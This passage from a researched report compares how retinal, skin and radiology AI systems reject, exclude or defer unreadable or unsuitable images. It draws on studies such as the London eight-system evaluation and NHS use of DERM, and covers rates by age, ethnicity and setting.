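The rejection rate also depends on who judges the images and what they are looking for. Review of Optometry, a trade magazine, describes a study that photographed 5,585 eyes with a hand-held camera. Readers at a central reading centre could not grade 5.8% of the eyes for retinopathy or 7.5% for swelling at the macula, while software rejected 15.4%.

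*Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 3% to 24% for ungradable images in clinical use. The range comes from only three studies, and the review also mentions worse results. Software rejected 36% of images in a German study in general practice. In a Taiwanese hospital clinic, only 981 of 1,432 photographs (69%) were good enough to analyse, although a trained technician took them in a dark room. The review's searches ended in January 2023, so it misses newer systems.

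### Rates in England and elsewhere

England has the largest set of figures. *Effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on diabetic retinopathy and referral levels* (Scanlon, Norridge and colleagues, 2025) reports results from all 57 local centres in the national programme. At the median centre, 2.6% of eyes were ungradable in 2019–20 and 3.1% in 2021–22. These are close to rates per patient, because the study appears to count only the worse eye of each person.

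The evidence that the ungradable rate increased overall is weak. The difference between the medians was not statistically significant, and the study's referral counts imply that in both years routine screening sent 2.7% of patients for a slit-lamp examination, the usual next step after poor photographs. Individual centres changed much more than the median, with the ungradable rate rising by more than 30% at 16 and falling by more than 30% at six. The researchers suggest that cataracts left untreated during the pandemic may explain the increase in the median.

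The highest rate comes from Temple University in Philadelphia. The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports that 42.5% of photographs from nine primary care sites were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from two eye clinics.

The table puts these figures beside others from earlier in the record.

| Setting | Counted per | Judged by | Drops and retakes | Ungradable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
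| England, 2019–20 | Worse eye of each patient | People | Drops | 2.6% (median centre) | Scanlon and colleagues |
| England, 2021–22 | Worse eye of each patient | People | Drops | 3.1% (median centre) | Scanlon and colleagues |
| North East London, 2021–22 | Visit | People | Drops | 2.8% | Rudnicka and colleagues |
| Ireland, one provider, 2022 | Appointment | People | Usually drops | 3.5% | Brennan and colleagues |
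| IDx-DR trial, 2017 | Patient | Software | Up to six attempts, drops if needed | 3.9% | Abràmoff and colleagues |
| Pittsburgh, 2015–18 | Examination, at least one eye | People | One photograph per eye | 12.1% | Bonilla-Escobar and colleagues |
| Dominica, 2021 | Patient, at least one eye | One grader | Drops | 12.3% | Kemp and colleagues |
| Hand-held camera study | Eye | People | Drops | 5.8% or 7.5% | Review of Optometry |
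| Hand-held camera study | Eye | Software | Drops | 15.4% | Review of Optometry |
| Three studies in a 2025 review | Image | Mostly software | Varied | 3% to 24% | Tran and colleagues |
| German general practice | Image | Ophthalmologist | Unclear | 16% | Tran and colleagues |
| German general practice | Image | Software | Unclear | 36% | Tran and colleagues |
| Eleven Thai clinics | Image | Software | Varied | More than 20% | Beede and colleagues |
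| Liberia, published 2026 | Photograph | Unclear | No drops | 26.7% | *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* |
| Temple University, eye clinics | Photograph | Apparently software | Unclear | 14.5% | The Hospitalist |
| Temple University, primary care | Photograph | Apparently software | Unclear | 42.5% | The Hospitalist |

Every rate above 20% is calculated per image. These rates may include failed attempts that the operator later replaced, so the share of patients who left without a result could be much lower.

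### When software rejects more than people do

In the hand-held camera study, the software rejected about twice as many eyes as the human readers did, or nearly three times as many as they rejected when grading for retinopathy. The gap was similar in the German study, where the software rejected 36% and the ophthalmologist 16%. Tran and colleagues report that the software there classed 41% of images as needing referral, compared with 24% for manual reading, so relying on the software would have raised referrals by 72%.

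In the later Thai trial, specialists agreed with only 64% of the software's "ungradable" ratings, and a panel of retinal fellows agreed with 58% (236 of 409).

The other rejections may still have been right. The quality check is meant to screen out photographs that the disease algorithm would get wrong, and a specialist may be able to read some of these, such as dim ones. The researchers in the hand-held study suspect that their software rejected so many eyes because its developers had trained it on photographs from a table-top camera. If the disease algorithm was trained on the same photographs, it may also have been less reliable on hand-held ones, in which case rejecting them was reasonable. To find out, researchers would have to run the disease algorithm on the rejected images and compare its answers with the specialists'.

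Software with a high overall rejection rate can still accept images that a person would reject. It could turn down 15% of eyes and accept some of the 7.5% that human readers could not grade.

### Cameras, drops and operators

The evidence is mixed on whether the camera model affects how many images are gradable. Tran and colleagues list three studies in which it made no difference, but they cite the Thai trial both for finding a difference between camera models and for finding none. Two studies also reported trouble with dirty lenses.

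Pupil-dilating drops have a clearer effect. In an American primary care study of IDx-DR, only 580 of the 1,052 gradable photographs (55%) were gradable without them. Age also mattered, with 94% of images gradable in patients under 70 and 85% in those over 70.

The Temple comparison suggests that the operator affects how many images are ungradable. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, and someone trained in eye photography took them in the eye clinics. Some of the primary care pictures showed an eyelid, or the curtains on the wall. All the operators had received training, so Madelyn Class, the medical student who led the study, suggests that some were rushed, out of practice or no longer interested. Differences between the patients seem unlikely to explain the gap, because more eye clinic patients had retinopathy (24% against 13%), which would if anything make them harder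 to photograph.

Inexperienced operators can do much better than this. In EyeArt's main trial, where most of the primary care operators had never photographed an eye, 90% of attempts succeeded without drops and 97% once staff could use them. The trial's eye clinics reached 98%. Trial staff probably had more time and closer supervision than the medical assistants at Temple, both of which a clinic can provide.

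### A quality prompt that nobody saw

Software can also have a low rejection rate because it accepts images it should reject. The system in Dominica, Medios AI, checks each photograph and prompts the operator to retake a poor one. But it has no "ungradable" result and grades every photograph, whatever the quality.

Kemp and colleagues ran the software only after the clinics had finished, so that its results could not influence the grader. This meant that nobody saw the prompts, and the software graded even the 52 patients whose photographs the grader could not read in either eye. Judging by the published tables, it classed 32 of them as needing referral and 20 as not. Its sensitivity was 77.5% with these patients included and 81.4% without them.

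The researchers think the higher figure is the better measure of the algorithm, because in normal use the prompt would lead to a retake. That is reasonable when a retake can help. But if the patient has a dense cataract, or a hurried operator ignores the prompt, the clinic still gets a grade, which IDx-DR's quality check prevents.

### Eight systems in London

The London evaluation is the best evidence on unreadable images that get through, because Rudnicka and colleagues tested eight commercial systems on the same photographs. They invited 25 companies, and eight took part. The images came from 201,438 visits by people with diabetes to the North East London screening programme in 2021 and 2022. None of the companies had used these images to develop its software or had access to the human grades. The researchers treated the graders' final grade for the worse eye as the correct answer.

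The systems were meant for triage, so a rejection counted as a positive result, just as a finding of disease did. A negative result meant that the software had read the images and found no disease.

Graders found referable disease at 24,479 visits, and the eight systems flagged between 83.7% and 98.7% of them. The systems flagged between 95.8% and 99.5% of visits with the advanced form of retinopathy. They differed far more in false alarms, flagging between 4.3% and 61.4% of visits at which graders saw no retinopathy.

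Those figures leave out the 5,622 visits that graders called ungradable. The researchers also calculated detection with these visits added to those with referable disease, since both groups need human review. A system that rejected every unreadable image would have flagged all 5,622, and its detection rate would have risen. Instead, the rate fell for all eight systems, with the largest drop for MONA, from 84.2% to 75.2%. MONA must have given a negative result to many patients whose photographs people could not read.

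Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers (2025), in *Supplementary appendix*, give the share of ungradable visits that each system flagged. The rest are the ones it cleared. (The counts in the table are approximate, because they come from rounded percentages.)

| System | Detection, ungradable visits left out | Detection, ungradable visits added | Ungradable visits cleared | Visits with no retinopathy flagged |
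|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 4.1% (231) | 26.4% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 16.3% (916) | 61.4% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 92.3% | 23.0% (1,293) | 50.6% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.0% | 35.1% (1,973) | 38.9% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 43.9% (2,468) | 18.2% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 83.5% | 44.0% (2,474) | 13.2% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 49.1% (2,760) | 8.6% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 63.8% (3,587) | 4.3% |

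England's programme expects human graders to detect more than 85% of referable disease. Six of the eight systems meet that standard when ungradable visits are excluded, and three do when they are included. The standard doesn't require software to count these visits, so the other three systems haven't failed it, but a programme choosing between products would want to know about the drop in detection.

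The systems with the fewest false alarms let the most unreadable images through. MONA had the lowest false-alarm rate and would have cut the number of visits graders had to review by 77%, the largest reduction among the eight systems. It also cleared about 3,870 visits with referable disease and nearly as many ungradable ones, which its headline sensitivity doesn't include. Nearly all of the missed disease was mild retinopathy with signs near the centre of the macula.

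EyeArt best separated the two groups, flagging 96% of ungradable visits and 26% of those with no retinopathy. NEC flagged 84% of ungradable visits but also most of those with no retinopathy. The published tables don't separate rejections from findings of disease, so EyeArt may have recognised poor images or mistaken blur for retinopathy. In triage the distinction makes little difference to the patient, because a person looks at the photographs either way. In an autonomous system it would determine whether the patient was told "disease detected" or "insufficient image quality".

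Some of the ungradable visits that the software cleared may have had readable images, since the English guidance requires graders to reject a set if they are in doubt. Most of the patients probably had no serious retinopathy, judging by studies that followed up people with ungradable images. But software clearance would have taken them out of the queue for human grading, and they would have lost the chance of a slit-lamp examination that might have found a cataract.

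### Results by age and ethnicity

The supplement also breaks down the ungradable visits by age and ethnicity. The last three columns show the share of these visits that three of the systems cleared.

| Group | Ungradable visits | Share of group's visits | Cleared by EyeArt | Cleared by Retmarker | Cleared by MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 42 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 45.2% |
| 30 to 44 | 134 | 0.6% | 5.2% | 46.3% | 55.2% |
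| 45 to 59 | 796 | 1.2% | 3.8% | 45.5% | 62.6% |
| 60 to 74 | 2,327 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 46.1% | 64.4% |
| 75 and over | 2,323 | 6.8% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 64.4% |
| White | 2,032 | 3.2% | 6.6% | 36.8% | 69.5% |
| Black | 1,157 | 3.4% | 1.9% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| South Asian | 1,809 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Other or unknown | 624 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 44.2% | 64.7% |

Adding ungradable visits lowered MONA's detection rate most among people aged 75 and over, from 76.2% to 59.1%. The software cleared 64.4% of unreadable images both in this group and among people aged 60 to 74, so it was no worse at recognising them in the oldest patients. The rate fell further in the oldest group because ungradable visits made up 42% of its combined total, compared with 19% across all ages.

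Age also affected false alarms. DRISTi flagged 19% of visits with no retinopathy among people aged 30 to 44 and 63% among those aged 75 and over. Some of these flags may have been rejections of images that graders could barely read. In the oldest group, DRISTi flagged 71% of ungradable visits, not much more than the 63% for visits with no retinopathy, so a positive result was weak evidence about whether the photographs were readable.

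MONA cleared a larger share of ungradable visits by White patients than by Black patients, and Retmarker did the opposite. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems performed about equally well across ethnic groups for the more serious grades of retinopathy, but this conclusion does not cover ungradable visits. Including those visits can widen the gaps between groups. MONA's detection rates were 82.5% for White patients and 84.6% for South Asian patients when ungradable visits were excluded, and fell to 69.3% and 77.9% when they were included.

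### Adding a letter chart

The researchers also tested whether a letter chart read at the appointment could catch what the software let through. They added a rule that a visit also counted as positive if the patient's vision was 6/12 or worse. A person with 6/12 vision has to stand 6 metres away to read what someone with normal sight can read at 12.

This raised the share of ungradable visits that MONA flagged from 36.2% to 79.6%. EyeArt's share rose from 95.9% to 97.6%. The rule probably works because a cataract that clouds the photograph also blurs the patient's sight, so a poor result on the eye chart is some indication of a poor image, even if no one assesses the image.

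Adding the letter chart also creates more work for human graders. The share of all visits that MONA would pass to them rose from 22.8% to 35.1%, an increase of about 24,800 visits. Roughly 2,440 of these were ungradable visits that the software alone had cleared, and about another 950 had referable disease that it had missed. The software and letter chart together would still have cleared about 1,150 ungradable visits.

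## How skin and radiology systems decline cases

Retinal cameras produce a standard set of photographs, but skin photographs can come from a hospital photographer or a patient's phone and can show almost any part of the body. Some skin software rejects blurred or dark photographs. Other systems exclude certain lesions (abnormal patches or growths, such as moles) even when the picture is sharp. In radiology, trained staff usually take the images, and software may decline an examination because it is the wrong type or because the software's output is too uncertain.

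### Photographs from patients and from staff

Patients tend to take worse photographs than clinicians do. *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology*, a review of research on diagnosing skin conditions from photographs, reports that roughly 5% to 20% of trained clinicians' pictures were of poor quality, compared with 10% to 40% of patients' pictures. One of the patient studies excluded nearly 10% of its images. Its participants were university students, and only about half took their own photographs, so the rate could be much higher among people who are less used to the technology or have nobody to help them photograph places like the middle of the back.

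Trained staff still take poor images. *Challenges in Teledermoscopy Diagnostic Outcome Studies* reviews studies that used a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light. In studies that trained their staff, up to 12% of images were poor, but one study reported 36% even though its GPs had attended a one-hour training session. Some of that difference may come from stricter grading, because the studies used different quality scales and did not define terms such as "poor" and "out of focus".

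On their first attempt, IDx-DR's operators failed about as often as those GPs, but the software alerted them while the patient was still there. A GP who sends a photograph to a dermatologist may not learn that it is blurred until the patient has gone home.

Studies also differ in what they do with poor photographs. Some leave them out of the results, which probably makes the diagnoses look more accurate than they would be in practice, since accuracy improves with image quality. One study sent patients with poor photographs to see a dermatologist in person. According to the review, poor photographs in general practice will probably lead to unnecessary referrals.

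### Feedback while the patient is taking the picture

Several groups have built software that checks the quality of a skin photograph before a clinician sees it. *TrueImage* (2020) describes an early version, designed to save clinicians from sorting out poor photographs and asking for new ones. The software rejected about 50% of the poor photographs and kept about 80% of the good ones.

At those rates, the software helps clinicians only modestly. Suppose patients send 100 photographs, 30 of them poor. The software rejects 15 of the poor ones and 14 of the 70 good ones, so nearly half of its rejections are mistakes. Of the 71 photographs it accepts, 15 are poor, so poor photographs make up 21% of those the clinician sees, down from 30%.

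But the calculation leaves out the many patients who will then send a better picture. The developers trained a second version on 1,700 photographs that clinicians had rated, and it also shows the patient what is wrong. It detects blur better than bad lighting (area under the curve 0.84 versus 0.70). In a pilot study of 98 patients, it reduced the number with a poor-quality image by 68%, a large improvement for a classifier whose overall area under the curve was only 0.78. Prompt feedback may help even when the classifier is mediocre, because a patient whose image is mistakenly rejected only has to take another photograph. The pilot was small, though, and some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

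Stanford has since turned the idea into a web app called True Image. According to Stanford Medicine's *Explore SEAL Apps*, the app assesses each photograph, and patients are expected to keep trying until it accepts one. The app then sends accepted photographs to the care team. Stanford finished recruiting for a clinical trial in autumn 2023.

The description gives no limit on attempts and no alternative for patients who never succeed. In the IDx-DR trial, a patient whose attempts ran out still got a final result that the clinic could act on and count. A patient who gives up on an app may leave no result. The clinic would then see only the successful photographs and could conclude that hardly anyone had trouble, even if the people who gave up had the most worrying lesions. A simple remedy would be to let patients, after a few attempts, either send their best photograph, marked as poor, or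 book an appointment.

Google's DermAssist, a consumer app, asks for three photographs of a skin, hair or nail problem from different angles. Hutson and Loh (2021), in *How DermAssist uses TensorFlow.js for on-device image quality checks*, explain that the app at first checked photographs after they were uploaded. This could frustrate people, especially with a slow connection or after several failed attempts, so Google moved the check onto the user's device. The app now warns about poor lighting while the user lines up the shot, and about blur before the photograph is uploaded.

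The Thai nurses who used Google's retinal software had also complained about slow uploads and retakes. Checking image quality on the device removes the wait for an upload, but the model has to be small enough to run on a phone. DermAssist's quality model uses one shared network to extract features from the photograph, then gives a separate yes-or-no output for each fault. Dermatologists had identified blur, bad lighting and pictures unsuitable for interpreting skin disease as the common faults. Google trained the model on more than 30,000 images, some of them synthetic. The separate outputs let the app name the fault in plain English, which a single quality score would not. Hutson and Loh do not report how often the app asks for another photograph or how many users give up.

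*Explainable Image Quality Assessments in Teledermatological Photography* presents ImageQX, another checker that gives its reasons. At 15 megabytes, it is small enough for a phone app. Its developers say that using it during their data collection would have kept 1,819 photographs that were poor or showed no skin from reaching dermatologists. That would have saved the dermatologists time, but the figure does not show how many of those patients would have managed a better picture. The developers planned a further study to measure the effect on patients.

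A live preview is harder to judge than a finished photograph. *Automatic Focus Assessment on Dermoscopic Images Acquired with Smartphones* tested software for phones with a dermatoscope attached. The software first checked the preview for unwanted objects or marks, then judged the focus. These steps were 97.3% and 83.7% accurate separately but 77.9% accurate together, compared with 86.2% for a check of the captured photograph. A live warning is still useful because it can prevent a bad photograph, but a second check after capture seems worthwhile.

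Rejecting ungradable images does not make the diagnosis itself reliable, and it would help little if an app missed most melanomas in sharp photographs. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas et al., 2023) cites an analysis of 43 smartphone apps that classify skin lesions. On average, the apps detected only 28% of melanomas, with a specificity of 81%.

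### Lesions that DERM does not assess

Thomas and colleagues studied a system made for hospitals rather than consumers. DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, analyses dermatoscope photographs of skin lesions for signs of cancer. Two English NHS trusts, in Birmingham and West Suffolk, used it for patients whom GPs had urgently referred with suspected skin cancer. Skin Analytics funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

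A medical photographer or healthcare assistant took the pictures with an iPhone and a dermatoscope lens. The same person decided whether DERM could assess the lesion. Its intended use excluded:

- patients under 18;
- lesions too large to fit within the lens, which is about 15 mm across;
- lesions that hair, tattoos or scars obscured;
- lesions under a nail, on the palms or soles, on the genitals or on mucous membranes, such as the inside of the mouth;
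- open ulcers and lesions that had already had a biopsy;
- rashes and other conditions that were not potentially cancerous.

Some of these exclusions resemble a retinal rejection. Hair over a mole, like a cataract in front of a retina, obscures features the software needs to analyse. Other exclusions apply even when the photograph is sharp. DERM does not assess moles on the sole of the foot because the company has not validated the software for that part of the body, so a retake would not help. This exclusion particularly affects people with dark skin, whose melanomas are most likely to occur in such places. Thomas and colleagues suggest using larger lenses for large lesions and collecting more data to develop and test DERM on the excluded sites.

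These rules exclude far more patients than poor image quality does in most retinal programmes. DERM assessed 10,925 of the 14,500 cases the two trusts saw between July 2021 and October 2022, leaving about 25% unassessed. *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer of the two versions in use did not assess 25% of cases in Birmingham and 17% in West Suffolk.

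Data from other NHS sites are similar. NICE, which advises the NHS on what treatments and technologies to use, reviewed DERM with the help of Walton and colleagues. NICE's *Committee discussion* reports company data in which about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible. The studies NICE considered excluded between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions because of characteristics such as hair or location.

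### The missing failure rate

Thomas and colleagues do not separate exclusions from technical problems in the 25%, so the figure does not show how often DERM failed on a lesion it was supposed to assess. NICE had wanted that information, and its *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions selected for referral* (2024) lists test failure rates, with reasons such as problems capturing the image, as an outcome separate from the share of lesions excluded. Walton and colleagues looked for failure rates and found none, published or unpublished. They submitted their report in March 2024, so newer figures may exist.

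The distinction matters for reducing the number of unassessed patients, because better training would help if most failures were blurred photographs, but the trusts would need different lenses if most were large lesions. Thomas and colleagues recommend that manufacturers carefully record ineligible patients and technical failures, as this affects the credibility of their results. Their own study is less useful because it did not report the two separately.

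DERM's published list of results consists of melanoma, five other cancerous, precancerous or atypical diagnoses, and "benign". It has no result for insufficient image quality. When several diagnoses are possible, DERM reports the most dangerous one whose score crosses its threshold, so it can label a lesion melanoma even if a harmless growth is more likely.

This rule deals with uncertainty by referring the patient, as Chow's rule would if a missed cancer were much worse than an unnecessary referral. In the data that Walton and colleagues analysed, DERM flagged 96.1% of cancers and cleared 65.4% of lesions that were not cancer. The rule also makes the label misleading to anyone who reads it as the most likely diagnosis, because "melanoma" can mean either that DERM found clear signs of melanoma or that it could not rule melanoma out.

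### What happens to the excluded patients

If DERM does not assess a patient, the patient stays on the urgent pathway and a hospital dermatologist reviews the photographs and medical history. The same happens if DERM assesses only some of the patient's lesions. A patient qualifies for discharge only if every lesion has a benign result, much as IDx-DR requires all four photographs to pass.

Exclusion therefore burdens these patients less than rejection did those in Thailand, who had to travel to another clinic. The dermatologist can often work from the existing photographs, because many exclusions result from the software's limits rather than poor image quality. NICE's committee noted that dermatologists could assess a large proportion of the ineligible lesions remotely. Exclusion mainly adds work for the dermatologists, whose time DERM is meant to save.

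Including the excluded patients makes the saving smaller. Walton and colleagues estimate that DERM, used without a human check, would refer 47.7% of the patients whom it assesses, roughly halving the number who need a dermatologist. But if it cannot assess 25% of patients and all of them go to a dermatologist too, the share of all patients referred is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.477 = 0.61

The reduction is then 39% instead of 52%. It would be 43% with West Suffolk's exclusion rate of 17%. In its economic model, the company assumed that DERM could assess 81% of people, compared with 90% for dermatologists working from photographs. The 81% figure was somewhat optimistic, since only about 75% of lesions were eligible in the company's own NHS data.

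In practice the saving was even smaller, because a dermatologist working with Skin Analytics checked every patient DERM cleared. Of all cases in Birmingham, the newer version judged 31% benign, but the dermatologist agreed to discharge only 18.7%. In West Suffolk, the corresponding figures were about 21% and 10.7%.

The second reader may have been too cautious. Across the two trusts, the newer version cleared 1,783 patients and the second reader overturned 734 (41%) of those decisions. None of the 734 turned out to have skin cancer. Thomas and colleagues argue that this is enough evidence to drop the second reading for low-risk lesions. The result is encouraging, but the other 1,049 patients went home without a further test. The researchers would learn of a missed cancer among them only if the patient came back, and none had by the time of the study.

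### Unsuitable lesions that got through

Staff also let through some lesions that DERM should not have assessed. The older version labelled as benign two melanomas that were growing beneath the skin, with no visible change on the surface. A panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert investigated and decided that the lesions had not been suitable for the service. A sharp photograph of normal-looking skin would pass any check for blur or lighting, so only the person examining the patient could have stopped these cases.

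A routine audit also found a few images from an unapproved type of dermatoscope, which Thomas and colleagues kept in their analysis. Software could perhaps learn to recognise such images, but the audit is a useful safeguard because it can catch mistakes that both the software and the photographer missed at the time.

Passing a case to a dermatologist does not guarantee the right answer. Four patients in Birmingham who first visited before July 2021 came back with a lesion that later proved to be cancer, in two cases melanoma. At one of the visits, DERM had recommended that a hospital dermatologist review the lesion, or staff had excluded it from assessment. Only one of the four patients returned within six months, so some of the lesions may have become cancerous between visits.

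### Approval and advice for skin software

When Google described DermAssist in 2021, the app had a CE mark as a class I device, the EU's lowest risk class, and was not available in the United States. DERM also started in class I, but moved to class IIa in the UK in June 2022 after an independent body examined the company's quality system and technical documents. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* now lists it as class III, the highest EU class. A device's class determines how closely an outside body examines it, but doesn't limit the share of lesions it can decline.

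NICE has conditionally recommended DERM for three years of NHS use while researchers gather more evidence. Its committee asked for better data on how many lesions DERM can assess compared with dermatologists working from photographs. It also wanted a healthcare professional to review DERM's results for people with black or brown skin, because few of them had taken part in the studies. This adds a condition based on the patient to the existing ones based on the lesion. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

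### How radiology software declines an examination

Radiology software can often decline an examination before it analyses the image. Hospitals usually store X-rays and scans in DICOM format, which keeps the image together with details such as the patient's age, the body part and the view. A program designed for frontal chest X-rays of adults can use these details to exclude a side view or an X-ray of a child. This check is quick, but if somebody has labelled a side view as frontal, the program also needs to check the image itself. In the London retinal evaluation's terms, a side view would be invalid and a corrupt file would be a technical failure.

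The consequences of a failure depend on what the software does. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers computer-assisted detection, in which software marks possible abnormalities on an image, such as a lump on a mammogram or a polyp in the colon. A clinician still reads the whole examination, so if the software fails, the patient gets the reading they would have had without it.

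An image without marks could mean that the software found nothing abnormal or that it never analysed the image, and a radiologist might mistakenly take the missing marks as reassurance. The software should therefore display a clear notice when it has not processed an examination, just as IDx-DR returns "insufficient image quality" instead of a blank result.

21 CFR 892.2070, the US rule for some of this software, addresses image quality. The manufacturer must show that the software improves clinicians' performance, and the test images must include enough cases from important subgroups, including those defined by how the images were acquired. This should reveal whether the software does badly with, for example, a particular kind of scanner. The rule also requires the label to describe when the device may fail, and gives poor image quality as an example. It does not set a maximum failure rate.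 The FDA has separate rules for software that helps staff acquire images, the radiology counterpart of an app that warns about blur, and for software that alerts clinicians to urgent cases.

Tuberculosis screening is closer to autonomous retinal screening, because many places that need it have few radiologists. Since 2021, World Health Organization recommendations have allowed software to replace human readers of chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening, but only for people aged 15 and over. A programme that follows this advice needs another plan for younger children and for any X-ray the software cannot process. If no radiologist is available, one option is to go straight to a laboratory test.

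### When software passes unclear cases to radiologists

Some radiology systems decline cases when their confidence in a result is low, even if the image is good, which is called confidence-based abstention. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports chest X-rays on its own only when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. It leaves all the others to radiologists, including those with obvious disease. The declined cases therefore include both clearly ill patients and patients whose results are uncertain, and the radiologist has to work out which is which.

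In mammography, researchers have studied a similar method called decision referral. The software clears examinations with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and passes the rest to radiologists. The method's results depend heavily on how well radiologists read the cases they receive.

In an invented example, 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer. The software clears 6,000 women, two of whom have cancer, and flags 200, of whom 28 have cancer. Radiologists read the remaining 3,800 examinations, which include 30 cancers. If they find 26 of the 30, or 87%, the combined system finds 54 of the 60 cancers, or 90%. But the software has already removed the easy cases, so the remaining cancers may be harder to see. If radiologists find only 21 of them, the total falls to 49, or 82%. A study that assumed radiologists read the referred examinations as accurately as examinations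 in general could therefore overestimate the combined system's performance.

PRAIM, a large study in Germany's breast screening programme, used a more cautious design. The software labelled examinations as normal when it had high confidence in that result. It also displayed an alert if a radiologist had called an examination normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious. It left the examinations in between unlabelled. Radiologists still made the decisions, so the study tested whether the labels and alerts help them, not whether software can safely clear women on its own.

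Google DeepMind's CoDoC, which its developers tested on mammograms and on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, chooses between existing diagnostic software and a clinician. It learns from past cases that include the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis, and finds the ranges of scores in which clinicians were more reliable than the software. It then passes new cases with scores in those ranges to a clinician. This is a form of learning to defer, and hospitals can add it without changing the diagnostic software.

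CoDoC uses only the score, not the image, so it can't tell a blurred mammogram from a sharp one that shows an ambiguous lump. Decision referral has the same weakness, so both methods need a separate quality check.

### Comparing retinal, skin and radiology systems

The table compares how these systems decline cases.

| System | Who takes the image | Why it declines | Who deals with the case next | Published rate |
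|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Clinic staff | Poor photographs after repeated attempts | Eye specialist, or clinic staff if they retest | 3.9% of patients in the main trial |
| DermAssist | The user | Blur, bad lighting or an unsuitable picture | The user, who takes another photograph | None in Google's description |
| DERM | Photographer or healthcare assistant | Patient's age, type of lesion, its size or location, or a technical problem | Hospital dermatologist | About 25% of cases at two trusts, with no separate figure for poor images |
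| Mammography decision referral | Radiographer | Uncertain score | Radiologist | Studies report the share passed to radiologists, which is not a rate of unreadable images |

The rates measure different things, so a lower rate does not mean better software. IDx-DR's 3.9% depends mostly on patients' eyes and the quality of the photography. DERM's 25% depends largely on which lesions the company has designed and tested the software to assess. The company could lower that rate by dropping an exclusion, without making the software better at reading the lesions it had excluded. In decision referral, developers determine the rate when they set the two thresholds.

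The reason for declining also determines who can help. A dermatologist can often assess a lesion from a photograph that DERM's rules exclude, and a radiologist can read a mammogram that the software could not classify confidently. But another reader is not enough for a patient with a dense cataract, who needs an eye examination.

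## Which patients are rejected most, and what it costs them

Old age and cataracts are the clearest predictors of an ungradable retinal photograph. Several studies also find more ungradable images among Black, Asian and poorer patients, but few separate the effects of ethnicity and poverty from those of age and eye disease.

### Age and eye disease

*A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Diabetic Retinal Image Interpretation* (2022) describes a test of EyeArt on photographs of 260 patients at a Temple University clinic in Philadelphia. Patients aged 60 and over had significantly more ungradable photographs than younger patients (p = 0.003). The researchers also looked for links with ethnicity and blood sugar, but the abstract reports a significant difference only for age.

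*Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports that, in screening records, people with ungradable images averaged 72 years old and had lower average blood sugar than people whose screening succeeded. The rejected patients are therefore not mainly people who manage their diabetes badly.

Inherited retinal disease has a different age pattern. When Naik and colleagues ran their quality classifier on 136,631 autofluorescence images, it accepted 39.0% of those from children under 15 and 82.5% of those from people aged 30 to 50. Children are harder to photograph, and some early-onset conditions damage much of the retina.

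Severe retinopathy can also make an eye harder to photograph. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the software on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff used no eye drops and took no more photographs once the software had rejected a set. The software rejected the photographs of 26.1% of patients, and staff could not get a full set from another 10.5%, so more than a third left without a result. Staff could not get a full set from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye.

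Many of these patients were probably older too, which accounts for some of the difference. Staff also failed to get a gradable image for 34% of the 97 patients who had already had laser treatment in the left eye. Those patients presumably had an eye specialist already, so a failed screening would harm them less than someone with undiagnosed disease.

### Ethnicity and deprivation

The largest study is from UK Biobank, a research project that follows more than 500,000 British adults. *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* (Warwick, Curran and colleagues, 2022) covers 68,514 participants whose retinas were imaged without eye drops in 2009 and 2010. About 6% of those photographed had no gradable photograph of either eye.

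Warwick and colleagues compared participants who had an ungradable photograph or scan of at least one eye with those whose images were gradable in both. Those with ungradable images were older, lived in more deprived areas, and included more men and more people from non-White backgrounds. They also had higher rates of every illness the researchers considered. The comparison doesn't adjust for any of these factors, so it can't show how much deprivation matters apart from age and illness.

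But age probably does not explain the ethnic difference. In *Ethnicity-Stratified Normative Retinal Vascular Features from the UK Biobank Using Deep Learning*, Injety, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied 6,843 healthy participants from the same project. The Black and Asian participants were about 48 years old on average and the White participants 54. If everyone who had imaging shows a similar age gap, the non-White participants should have had fewer ungradable images, not more.

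Naik and colleagues found a larger gap among patients with inherited retinal disease:

| Ethnicity | Patients | Gradable images |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 293 | 67.7% |
| Mixed | 30 | 67.8% |
| Black | 89 | 74.5% |
| Other | 278 | 78.9% |
| White | 991 | 80.2% |
| Unknown | 240 | 82.6% |

The differences between ethnic groups are statistically significant overall, but the figure for mixed ethnicity has a margin of error of 14 points. Genetic diagnosis may explain part of the gap, because acceptance varied by gene and the genes may not be equally common in every ethnic group. The classifier accepted 93.1% of images from patients with a faulty *PRPH2* gene but only 27.1% from those with a faulty *RDH12* gene. The classifier may also be less accurate for some groups than others, since the researchers checked it against an expert panel on only 133 images.

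### Counts from two IDx-DR trials

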